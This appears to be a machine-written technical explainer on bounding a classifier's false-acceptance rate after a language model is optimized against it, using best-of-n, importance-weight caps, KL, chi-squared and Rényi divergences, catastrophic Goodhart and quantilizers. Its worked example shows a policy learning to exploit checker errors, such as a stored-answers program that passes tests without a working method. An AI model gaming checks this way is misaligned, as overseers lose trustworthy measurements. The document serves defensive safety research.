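# Limiting policy divergence so that a classifier's error bound survives optimization

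## What a classifier's error bound covers and how optimization undoes it

For example, a language model might answer medical questions while a classifier screens the answers for false claims. People can label a sample of answers by hand, count the classifier's mistakes and compute an upper bound on its error rate. That bound applies to the answers the model was giving when the sample was taken. If the developer then optimizes the model to score better on the classifier, the mix of answers changes and the bound may no longer hold. The same problem arises wherever one program judges another's outputs. One remedy is to limit policy divergence, which means restricting how far the model can move from its earlier behavior, so that the old measurement still implies something about the new answers.

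In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output y for a given prompt x. A language model is therefore a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains this to statisticians by treating the prompt as a covariate and the response as a random draw from a distribution that depends on it. The reference policy, Q, is the one whose outputs people labelled. The optimized policy, P, is the result of training the model, or selecting among its outputs, to score well on the classifier. The classifier scores each output and accepts it if the score reaches a fixed threshold.

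A false acceptance occurs when the classifier accepts an unacceptable output. Three different rates describe how often this happens, and papers often give them similar names. Suppose Q produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them unacceptable, and the classifier accepts 5 of the unacceptable outputs and 795 of the 900 acceptable ones.

- The false-acceptance rate, ε, is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. It is the probability that an output is both unacceptable and accepted.
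- The error among accepted outputs is 5 in 800, or about 0.6%. It equals ε divided by the acceptance rate.
- The false-positive rate, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, define it in their survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, is 5 in 100, or 5%. It is the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier lets through.

Someone who acts on accepted outputs cares most about the error rate among them, which *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) and *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both certify. But a bound on ε is easier to carry from one policy to another. Whether an output is a false acceptance doesn't depend on which policy produced it, so ε is an average over all outputs that changes only when their frequencies change. The error rate among accepted outputs is a ratio, and optimization changes both its numerator and its denominator.

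### From labelled outputs to a bound

To bound ε, a developer draws m outputs from Q, runs the classifier on them and has people label them to form a calibration set. If the true rate is ε, the set contains no false acceptances with probability (1 − ε)^m. Setting that probability to 5% and solving gives ε ≈ 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, a set with no false acceptances would occur less than one time in twenty. So 3,000 labels without a false acceptance support an upper limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence.

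Medical researchers use the same calculation, called the "rule of three", for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but warns that zero detected events do not show that a drug never causes the effect. It also advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to labels, because a labeller who misses subtle faults will produce a clean calibration set even if the outputs contain them. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but the sample size is then that of the subgroup. If 300 of the 3,000 calibration outputs answer medical prompts, clean labels bound the rate on medical prompts at 1%, ten times the overall bound.

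When the calibration set does contain errors, the standard bound is Clopper–Pearson, the largest error rate statistically compatible with the observed count. One false acceptance in 3,000 raises the 95% limit from 0.10% to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%. Certification takes many more examples when the true error is close to the target. Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true error is 5%, 450 accepted examples in each of fifty groups give each group an 80% chance of being certified at no more than 10% error. If the true error is 9%, each group needs 13,407 examples. This matters for optimization because a policy can move only if the measured error is below the tolerable error.

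All of these calculations assume that the calibration outputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the outputs to which the bound will apply, and that the developer fixed the classifier before calibration. The 0.1% figure therefore applies to this classifier only when it is used with this policy.

### A small example

Suppose a model writes programs and a classifier accepts any program it scores at 0.5 or higher. The model has only five types of output, one of which is a program that stores the answers to the known tests and contains no working method. Q almost never writes such a program, but the classifier gives it the highest score.

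The simplest way to optimize against the classifier is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from Q and keeps the highest-scoring one. It involves no training, and its output frequencies follow directly from those of Q. Best-of-n selects a stored-answers program whenever at least one appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9995^n.

| Output type | Acceptable? | Score | Under Q | Best-of-4 | Best-of-32 | Best-of-1,000 |
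|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | no | 0.99 | 0.05% | 0.20% | 1.59% | 39.35% |
| Correct, documented | yes | 0.90 | 50.00% | 93.58% | 98.41% | 60.65% |
| Correct, terse | yes | 0.80 | 30.00% | 6.07% | ~0% | ~0% |
| Visible bug | no | 0.20 | 15.00% | 0.16% | ~0% | ~0% |
| Empty answer | no | 0.10 | 4.95% | ~0% | ~0% | ~0% |
| **False-acceptance rate** | | | **0.05%** | **0.20%** | **1.59%** | **39.35%** |

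Under Q the true false-acceptance rate is 0.05%. About 22% of calibration sets of 3,000 outputs would contain no stored-answers program, and a developer with such a set would report a limit of 0.1%, which is correct. Best-of-4 already raises the rate to twice that limit, and best-of-1,000 raises it to nearly 400 times the limit. Selection changes only how often each output appears. The stored-answers program was unacceptable from the start, and the classifier already accepted it.

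At first, optimization raises the share of acceptable outputs, from 80% under Q to 99.6% under best-of-4. Bugs and empty answers disappear because the classifier judges them correctly, and this gain hides the growth of the one type of output it misjudges. The share of acceptable outputs peaks at n = 5 and then declines, but a developer who watches only the classifier's scores would see steady improvement throughout.

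### Why this differs from ordinary distribution shift

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the rule that connects inputs to labels stays the same. The cause is usually unrelated to the classifier, such as new users arriving or a company applying the system to a new task. Balaji set acceptance thresholds for language models' solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then applied them unchanged to other benchmarks, in 72 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. The error among accepted outputs exceeded its target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the overall error rate on the new task was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. Ordinary shift can therefore push the error above the bound or leave it well below, depending on the new inputs.

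Optimization causes what *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls feedback covariate shift. In the paper's example, a protein engineer trains a model to predict how well proteins perform, then uses it to propose new ones. The labelling rule stays the same, because a protein's performance doesn't depend on the model, but the model's predictions now determine which proteins the engineer examines. Similarly, a policy optimized against a classifier produces outputs that the classifier scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Liu and colleagues make the same point about reward models, which are learned scoring functions. Good accuracy on the old distribution of responses does not guarantee good behaviour on the new one, because optimization can concentrate on regions where the model's error is large.

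How much harm a classifier's errors do depends on how its score is used. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, distinguishes scores that only sort existing candidates from scores that a search tries to maximize. Rare mistakes average out over the data when the score is used for sorting, but under search a single rare region of wrong scores is enough to make the score unusable, as happens with the stored-answers program in the table.

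Measurements on real models support this, though the most relevant one is small. Balaji set thresholds on ordinary outputs of two 4-billion-parameter models, applied them to best-of-n outputs, and calculated the ratio of the error among accepted outputs to the target error. Between n = 1 and n = 32, this ratio rose for three of the four main pairings of model and scoring method (from 0.87 to 1.52, from 0.78 to 1.12 and from 0.92 to 1.25) and stayed at about 0.7 for the fourth. The experiment shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size, because the ratios count only the 3% to 14% of trials in which the procedure certified a threshold, and the targets were loose, at 10% and 16% error.

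Training can optimize against a classifier much more strongly than picking among 32 samples can. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Only 0.6% of the trained model's first attempts were correct, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Random mistakes do far less damage, because a policy cannot learn to exploit errors that have no pattern. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and their model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the noise. On this evidence, a low measured ε gives little assurance by itself, because the damage depends on whether optimization can reach the few outputs the classifier misjudges. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and that nobody has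 directly measured how far such audits understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

A shift caused by optimization is easier to deal with in one respect. A developer who optimizes a language model has both the old and new policies and can compute the probability that each assigns to any given output, whereas a hospital that receives a new population of patients has to estimate how it differs from the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that an agent's action probabilities are known under each candidate policy, even though the world's response to an action is not. If the prompts keep coming from the same source, only the policy changes, and the developer can measure and limit that change.

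### Measuring and limiting the move

The basic quantity is the importance weight, or likelihood ratio, w = P(y|x)/Q(y|x), which states how many times more probable an output has become. Under best-of-32 the stored-answers program has a weight of about 32. Weights connect the two error rates exactly:

false-acceptance rate under P = average under Q of (w × 1 if the output is a false acceptance, 0 otherwise).

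In the example, this gives 0.05% × 31.8 = 1.59%. But a clean calibration set contains no false acceptances to reweight, so the developer needs a limit on w that also covers unseen outputs. A weight cap, c, sets this limit by requiring w ≤ c for every output. Prinster and colleagues choose the cap from labelled outputs of a safe policy.

Other measures summarize the weights in a single number. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, D = KL(P‖Q), is the average of ln w under P, measured in nats, and is zero when the policies are identical. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of w under Q and is more sensitive to large weights. The main weakness of KL as a safeguard is that it can stay small while a rare output becomes far more common. In the example, best-of-32 has a KL divergence of 0.72 nats, and the stored-answers program contributes only 0.05 of that, although its probability has grown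 32-fold. A weight cap of c limits KL to at most ln c, but a limit on KL does not cap the weights.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so divergence can be measured at the level of tokens or whole sequences. Token-level divergence compares the two policies' distributions for the next token at one position, and sequence-level divergence compares their distributions over complete outputs. Weights multiply along the sequence, so an output of 500 tokens, each 1% more probable under P than under Q, has a sequence-level weight of about 145. The classifier's error bound concerns whole outputs, so sequence-level divergence is the relevant measure.

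During training, developers usually limit divergence in one of two ways. A KL penalty subtracts λ × KL(P‖Q) from the reward, so a larger λ penalizes divergence from Q more heavily. A trust region limits how far a single training update may move the policy from its previous version. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm that Liu and colleagues describe, approximates a trust region by clipping the ratio between the new and previous policies' probabilities. Because each update is limited relative to the previous policy rather than Q, many small permitted steps can still add up to a large distance from Q.

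Recalibration, or labelling fresh outputs from P and measuring the error again, avoids the transfer problem altogether. But it requires new labels, and *No Free Checker* points out that a correction made once stops holding after the next round of training, so there is interest in making one calibration set last. Developers already limit divergence routinely, but Prinster and colleagues observe that they mostly choose the limit by trial and error, although they want a stated level of risk. The open question is how far the policy can move while still meeting a given error target, and what the developer loses by stopping there.

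Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, so a developer with a certified error limit of 0.1% who can tolerate 0.2% can use best-of-2 but no larger n. In the example, best-of-2 yields 95.9% acceptable outputs, compared with 99.6% for best-of-4. A limit of 1,000 on the weights would allow much stronger optimization, but the transferred error bound would then be 100%, which excludes nothing.

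## Translating a divergence limit into an error bound

The limit for best-of-2, at most twice the old error rate, is the simplest case of a change-of-measure inequality. Such an inequality gives an upper limit on an event's probability under P, based on its probability under Q and a limit on the divergence between P and Q. Each measure of divergence has its own inequality. For best-of-16, the resulting limit on the false-acceptance rate ranges from 1.6% to 96%, depending on the measure.

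E is the set of all false acceptances, so Q(E) = ε, and the goal is to bound p = P(E). The prompts come from the same source under both policies. A developer never knows ε exactly and has to use the upper confidence limit from the calibration set instead, which is safe because all the bounds rise with ε. The developer may also choose P after looking at the calibration labels, provided the classifier stays fixed, because if the confidence limit on ε is correct, the bound holds for every policy within the divergence limit.

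### The inequalities and when they are exact

The bound for the weight cap follows directly from the reweighting formula in the previous section. If no weight exceeds c,

P(E) ≤ cε.

The bound is exact for a policy that makes every false acceptance c times as frequent as under Q. Such a policy may also make acceptable outputs more frequent, since the cap applies to each output separately. Quantilizers, which sample from the best-scoring fraction of Q's outputs, satisfy a cap by construction.

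When a few outputs exceed the cap, a standard result gives the bound P(E) ≤ cε + P(w > c), which treats every output above the cap as a false acceptance. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) reduces the second term by counting only the excess, so that an output with weight w > c contributes the fraction 1 − c/w of its probability. If ε is 0.1%, the cap is 16, and 0.5% of P's outputs have a weight of 20, the standard bound is 1.6% + 0.5% = 2.1% and the tighter one is 1.6% + 0.1% = 1.7%.

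The chi-squared bound rests on an identity: p − ε equals the average under Q of (w − 1) × (1_E − ε), where 1_E is 1 for a false acceptance and 0 otherwise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of the first factor is χ² and that of the second is ε(1 − ε), which gives

P(E) ≤ ε + √(χ² · ε(1 − ε)).

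A policy attains this bound if w takes one value on all false acceptances and a second, lower value on everything else.

For KL, the trick is to sort the outputs into false acceptances and the rest. The divergence then splits into three parts:

KL(P‖Q) = kl(p‖ε) + p × (divergence within E) + (1 − p) × (divergence outside E).

The first part, kl(p‖ε) = p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)), is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and ε. The other two parts cannot be negative, so a limit D on the total also limits the first part, and the bound is the largest p for which kl(p‖ε) ≤ D. There is no simple formula for that p, but a computer can find it in a few steps of trial and error. A policy attains the bound when it changes how often false acceptances occur without changing the mix within either of the two groups. Liu, Fan and Gündüz apply the same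 reduction to two coins for a family of divergences that includes chi-squared, and argue that no tighter bound can be derived from ε and the divergence alone.

Many papers use a weaker bound that anyone can solve by hand. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(p‖ε) ≥ 2(p − ε)², and so

P(E) ≤ ε + √(D/2).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses Pinsker's inequality to limit how much a bounded reward can improve. Pinsker's bound is close to exact for small changes in an event that happens about half the time, but very loose for a rare event such as a false acceptance. An inequality in *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) rearranges to p ≤ (D + ln 2)/ln(1/ε), which is tighter for rare events and simpler to compute than the exact bound. At ε = 0.1% and D = 1 nat, it gives 24.5%, compared with 22% from the exact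 calculation and 71% from Pinsker.

The Rényi divergences connect all of these measures. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α = ln(average under Q of w^α) / (α − 1).

Raising the weights to a higher power gives the largest ones more influence, so D_α never falls as α increases. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, at α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest weight. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) gives the matching inequality for events, which in the present notation reads

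P(E) ≤ (ε · e^(D_α))^((α − 1)/α).

At infinite order, this formula becomes the weight-cap bound. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the formula stops being useful, so the two-coin calculation is better for KL divergence (α = 1).

### Best-of-16 under each bound

Best-of-n is a convenient test case because its weights have a simple form. Rank all possible outputs by score and let u, between 0 and 1, be an output's position in the ranking. A draw from Q has a uniformly distributed position, and the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). That density is the importance weight. It rises to n for the top-ranked output and is close to zero for most of the ranking. Averaging the appropriate function of it gives Mroueh's formulas:

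- KL(P‖Q) = ln n − (n − 1)/n
- χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)
- D_α = ln(n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)) / (α − 1)
- KL(Q‖P) = n − 1 − ln n

These formulas are exact if the score is continuous and no two outputs share the same score. A language model has a finite number of possible outputs, so for it the formulas are only upper limits. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that the KL formula, which researchers had long reported as exact, can be far too high. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The policy can at most always pick the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the previous section's program-writing example, the formula gives 2.50 nats at n = 32, but the true divergence is 0.72 nats because half of Q's outputs are of one well-scored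 type.

The formula is accurate when Q rarely produces the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For best-of-16 that is 480δ, so if the most likely output has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the formula is off by at most 0.005 nats. They also propose an estimate based on the probability of the selected output, which tracks the true divergence more closely. They conjecture that this estimate is never too low on average, which they checked in tens of thousands of numerical experiments but did not prove. The formula is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants a guarantee, because it can overestimate the divergence but never underestimate it.

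With ε = 0.1%, the bounds for best-of-16 are as follows.

| What the developer knows | Value for best-of-16 | Bound on the false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 16 | 1.6% |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 2.52 nats | 1.9% |
| Rényi divergence, order 4 | 2.33 nats | 3.2% |
| Chi-squared | 7.26 | 8.6% |
| KL, two-coin bound | 1.835 nats | 36% |
| KL, Pinsker | 1.835 nats | 96% |

The true worst case for best-of-16 is 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.59%, so the weight cap is almost exact here and the KL bound is more than twenty times too high.

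All six rows describe the same policy, and the looser bounds are still correct. They are loose because many other policies have the same KL divergence as best-of-16, and some of them are much more dangerous. One makes every false acceptance 360 times as frequent, which best-of-16 cannot do. A developer who reports only the KL divergence has to allow for that policy too.

The ranking of the bounds can change at large n. For best-of-1,000, the cap bounds the error rate at 100%, KL at 90% and chi-squared at 71%, while the true worst case is 63%. The cap is the weakest here because it allows every output a weight of 1,000, although only the top-ranked outputs get weights near that. All three bounds are too high to be useful to anyone who needs a reliable classifier. But at error rates low enough to be worth guaranteeing, the cap gives a much tighter bound than the other two.

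### What a KL limit permits

Developers limit KL more often than any other divergence during training, so it matters how quickly its bound deteriorates. The table shows the result for ε = 0.1%. The last column, discussed below, shows the result when the divergence is limited in the opposite direction.

| Limit D (nats) | KL(P‖Q) ≤ D | Same limit, Pinsker | KL(Q‖P) ≤ D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
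| 0.1 | 3.7% | 22% | 10% |
| 1 | 22% | 71% | 64% |
| 3 | 53% | vacuous | 95% |
| 6.9 | 100% | vacuous | 99.9% |

The KL bound becomes vacuous at D = ln(1/ε), which is 6.9 nats here, because it then allows an error rate of 100%. A policy that produces only false acceptances, in the same proportions as Q does, has exactly that divergence. The divergence is measured over whole sequences, so for an output of 500 tokens, 6.9 nats is an average of only 0.014 nats per token.

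Collecting more labels does little to tighten the KL bound, because ε enters it through its logarithm. Ten times as many clean labels would lower ε from 0.1% to 0.01%. That would cut a weight-cap bound tenfold, but the KL bound at 1 nat would fall only from 22% to 16%. The vacuity threshold would rise from 6.9 to 9.2 nats.

For a chosen p, the policy that attains the KL bound multiplies the probability of every false acceptance by p/ε and that of every other output by (1 − p)/(1 − ε). At 1 nat, this makes each false acceptance about 221 times as frequent and every other output 22% less frequent. An increase this large fits within the limit because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor, and ln 221 is only 5.4 nats and applies to only 22% of the policy's outputs.

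Ordinary training could produce this policy. Mroueh gives the standard result that, under a KL penalty with coefficient λ, the optimal policy assigns each output a probability proportional to Q(y) · e^(reward/λ). If the reward were 1 for false acceptances and 0 for everything else, a λ of about 0.18 would yield the worst case at 1 nat. No one would deliberately train on such a reward, and a real classifier also gives high scores to good outputs, so part of the permitted divergence goes to making those more likely. In the program-writing example, best-of-32 has a true false-acceptance rate of 1.59%, while its actual divergence of 0.72 nats and the true ε of 0.05% give a KL bound of 15%. The gap reflects how much of the divergence went to correct programs, but a developer who knows only ε and D cannot tell how it was divided between correct programs and false acceptances.

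The order of the two policies also matters. KL(P‖Q) averages the log weight over the outputs of P, and KL(Q‖P) averages its negative over the outputs of Q. KL(Q‖P) is large when P stops producing outputs that Q produced. Outputs that Q hardly ever produces contribute almost nothing to it, however common they become under P. Liu, Fan and Gündüz derive the bound for this direction, again from two coins, with p and ε swapped. With a limit of 1 nat, it allows a false-acceptance rate of about 64%, almost three times the rate allowed by the same limit on KL(P‖Q).

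Worse, that 64% hardly depends on the calibration set. Even if no outputs from Q were falsely accepted, 63% of a policy P's outputs could be, with KL(Q‖P) still at 1 nat. For the same policy, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite. Papers call the two directions "forward" and "reverse" KL. A developer who reads that a method controls "the KL divergence" needs to check which direction it controls before using it in a bound.

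### Limits averaged over prompts

So far D has been a single number, but a language model has a separate output distribution for every prompt. Mroueh limits the average divergence over prompts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the limit to hold for each prompt. Beirami and colleagues point out that, in practice, training optimizes an average over a set of prompts.

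Limiting the average divergence over prompts is enough to bound the overall false-acceptance rate. The prompts have the same distribution under both policies, so the divergence between the two distributions of prompt–output pairs equals this average, and the two-coin bound applies to it unchanged. If the average is 0.1 nats, the overall rate is at most 3.7%.

A limit on average divergence across prompts guarantees almost nothing for a single prompt. A policy could copy Q exactly on 98.6% of prompts and use the whole divergence allowance on the other 1.4%, at 6.9 nats each. If ε were 0.1% on every prompt, users sending those 1.4% of prompts could receive only false acceptances, and the overall false-acceptance rate would still be only about 1.5%.

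In the medical example, which involves a larger group, the calibration set bounds the error under Q on medical prompts at 1%. If medical prompts make up a tenth of the total and the policy changes only on them, an average limit of 0.1 nats allows 1 nat on medical prompts, which raises their error bound to 36%. A limit of 0.1 nats on every prompt would lower that bound to 8%. A weight cap avoids this problem because leaving most prompts unchanged does not raise the cap on the rest.

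Even a divergence limit that holds for every prompt doesn't give an error bound for every prompt. A per-prompt bound also requires Q's error rate on each prompt, which can't be determined from 3,000 prompts with one labelled answer each. If Q always fails on one prompt in a thousand, ε can still be 0.1%, and P will fail on that prompt even if P is identical to Q.

### Losses without an upper limit

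A false acceptance counts as one error whether it wastes a minute or ruins a patient's health. Some developers will want to limit average harm instead, or to know how far an average reward can drift from what they want. If the harm or reward has no upper limit, a KL limit can fail to bound its average at all.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for proxy rewards, which are scores that stand in for the developer's true goal. The theorem covers heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under Q, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit.

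The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of rewards above t to k/t, for some constant k, while keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. This adds at least about k to the average reward, because outputs with rewards above t now have a total probability of k/t. The divergence is roughly (k/t) × ln(1/Q(reward > t)). If the reward has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises, while the gain in average reward remains.

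Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under Q, and k = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy gives 1% of its probability to outputs that Q produces once in a billion draws. The average reward rises from 1.5 to about 16.5, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the rise is just as large, but the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, so that the reward exceeded t with probability e^(−t), the same construction would have a divergence of about 10 nats at both thresholds.

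For light-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite, that the average reward can rise only a limited amount and that this rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Mroueh shows that the average rises by at most √(2σ²D) if the reward's tails under Q are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Pinsker's bound is this result with σ² = 1/4, the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. It is so loose for rare errors because an event with a probability of 0.1% has a variance of only about 0.001.

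Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into true utility plus error and show that, when only the error is heavy-tailed, some policies with almost no divergence from Q have arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than Q. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Other forms of optimization can fail too. If a developer keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and the error is independent of utility and sufficiently heavy-tailed, then average utility returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent, and utility has no ceiling, stronger optimization raises true utility without limit. But Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice, which they offer as one explanation for why real models still get worse under heavy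 optimization when their rewards look light-tailed.

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues made the first measurements of whether real reward models have heavy tails, though their results are now mostly of historical interest. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked roughly normal except for the larger model's rewards on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have diverged from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gained less than 0.03 points of average reward, so that sequence could not raise average reward much at low KL. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Zhang and colleagues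 also describe common open reward models as often light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and had to build heavy tails into the rewards for some of their experiments.

The theorem does not invalidate a bound on the false-acceptance rate, because false acceptance is a 0-or-1 variable and so has no tail. In the construction above, the probability moved above the threshold is k/t, which goes to zero along with the divergence, and only the size of the rewards grows. The same construction applied to harm, however, would keep false acceptances rare while making each one worse. A clean calibration set does not rule this out, because it limits how often errors occur under Q but does not show how bad the unseen errors are.

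There are several ways to bound expected harm as well:

- If no error can do more than a fixed amount of harm H, expected harm is at most H times the bound on p. Kwa and colleagues warn against simply cutting off a loss that really is unlimited. A trading system whose gains and losses count only up to a fixed amount has no reason to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.
- A weight cap multiplies expected harm by at most c, with no condition on its tail.
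- A chi-squared limit gives an expected harm under P of at most √((1 + χ²) × average squared harm under Q). This is the order-2 case of an inequality for any non-negative loss, due to Bégin and colleagues, which *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) restates and proves.

A chi-squared limit would rule out the policies in the example above. With t = 1,000, the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for Rényi limits of any order above 1, provided the reward's tail is lighter than the power law in that example. Under a limit of order 2, the weights in the optimal policy grow in proportion to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, rather than exponentially as under KL.

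The last two remedies assume that the developer knows the average harm, or average squared harm, under Q. If harm is heavy-tailed, a sample of 3,000 can badly underestimate both, because one event missing from the sample may account for most of the total. Unbounded harm is therefore difficult to measure under Q, even before any optimization.

### From a target error rate to a limit

A developer usually starts with an error rate that the application can tolerate and needs to know how far the policy may move. Let τ be the highest acceptable false-acceptance rate under P. Because the policies that attain the cap, chi-squared and KL bounds all raise false acceptances by a uniform factor, it's enough to ask how far such a policy has moved when it reaches τ:

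- largest weight cap: c = τ/ε
- largest chi-squared divergence: (τ − ε)²/(ε(1 − ε))
- largest KL divergence: D = kl(τ‖ε)

The permitted values for ε = 0.1% are as follows. The last three columns give the largest n for which best-of-n meets each limit, calculated from the formulas above.

| Target τ | c | χ² | KL (nats) | n by cap | n by χ² | n by KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
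| 1% | 10 | 0.081 | 0.014 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 50 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 50 | 6 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 9.8 | 0.37 | 100 | 21 | 2 |

An entry of n = 1 means no selection. Under the weight cap, a developer who can tolerate ten times the calibrated error may use best-of-10. At that tolerance, the KL argument permits a divergence of only 0.014 nats, which is too little to justify even best-of-2, whose divergence is 0.19 nats.

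If the target refers to the error rate among accepted outputs, the developer first multiplies it by P's acceptance rate, which they can measure without labels. If 90% of P's outputs pass and at most 1% of accepted outputs may be wrong, the target for p is 0.9%, and the largest cap is 9.

The developer can also fix the divergence and solve for ε. Cauchois and colleagues do this in conformal prediction, which produces sets of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) describes their method as calibrating to a stricter error level, chosen so that the original target still holds for any new distribution within a given divergence. Solving for ε also gives the number of clean labels a classifier would need. For a target of 10% and a KL limit of 1 nat, ε must be below 0.00018%, which takes about 1.7 million clean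 labels. With a weight cap of 16 instead, ε can be as high as 0.625%, which takes only 480 clean labels, even though that cap allows a KL divergence of up to 2.77 nats.

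## Capping importance weights and choosing the cap from data

The bound cε is useful only if a developer can keep a real policy under the cap and knows how large a cap the calibration data support. Researchers learned to build capped policies about ten years before they had a method for choosing the cap from data.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a q-quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution Q by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/q times as probable as under Q, and the rest get probability zero, so the largest weight is exactly 1/q. A 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the top 10%, therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of Q, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at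 most 100 times.

This limit applies to every nonnegative cost, including costs that nobody thought to specify. MIRI gives the example of a system that must lower cancer rates. If it maximizes its score, it might do so by spreading another fatal illness. If Q almost never proposes such a plan, a quantilizer will rarely adopt it. The limit also covers plans that hand the task to a second system that maximizes the score, which is a known loophole for agents that only have to find a good enough solution.

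Taylor also proved that no policy with the same limit on costs has a higher average score. The limit must hold for every possible cost, including a cost of 1 on a single output and 0 on all the others, so no output can become more than 1/q times as probable. The best policy under that cap is the quantilizer, which raises the highest-scoring output to its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

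In the program-writing example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 has the same cap as best-of-2 and the same false-acceptance rate, 0.1%. But 99.9% of the quantilizer's outputs are acceptable, compared with 95.9% for best-of-2, which still returns a buggy program or an empty answer when both draws are bad.

Best-of-n is a rough quantilizer. If a developer draws N outputs from Q and picks one at random from the best k, no weight can exceed N/k. Best-of-16 is the case N = 16 and k = 1, so its cap is 16. Picking at random from the best 10 of 160 has the same cap and comes closer to an exact quantilizer, but needs ten times as many samples.

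The main objection to quantilizers is that someone has to supply a trustworthy base distribution Q and a value for q. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on Q, and that it does badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions under Q tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer can multiply Q's errors, so if Q is wrong 5% of the time, a q of 0.05 guarantees nothing. A calibration set partly answers this objection because it measures how often Q produces false acceptances.

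*Explained simply quantilizers* suggests setting q according to one's tolerance for risk, but the developer must still turn that tolerance into a number. *When to use quantilization* points to a way of doing so. If the score can omit losses but not benefits, a quantilizer gives the best lower bound on the true value of its actions. This bound is the average score of the top fraction q minus 1/q times the expected hidden loss under Q, and the developer can choose the q that maximizes it. Suppose a false acceptance is a loss of 20 on the scale of the classifier's score, and the calibration set bounds the false-acceptance rate at 0.1%. The expected hidden loss under Q is then at most 0.02. In the program-writing example, the lower bound is 0.71 with no selection, 0.86 at q = 0.5 and 0.70 at q = 0.1, and the best choice is about 0.5.

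### Clipping a policy that is already trained

A quantilizer only selects among Q's outputs. Many developers instead have a trained policy P that is enormously more likely than Q to produce certain outputs. Prinster and colleagues keep as much of P as a cap allows. For each output they take the smaller of P(y|x) and cQ(y|x), and then divide by Z, the sum of these smaller values over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

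P_c(y|x) = min(P(y|x), cQ(y|x)) / Z.

This clipped policy equals Q when c is below the smallest weight and equals P when c is above the largest weight.

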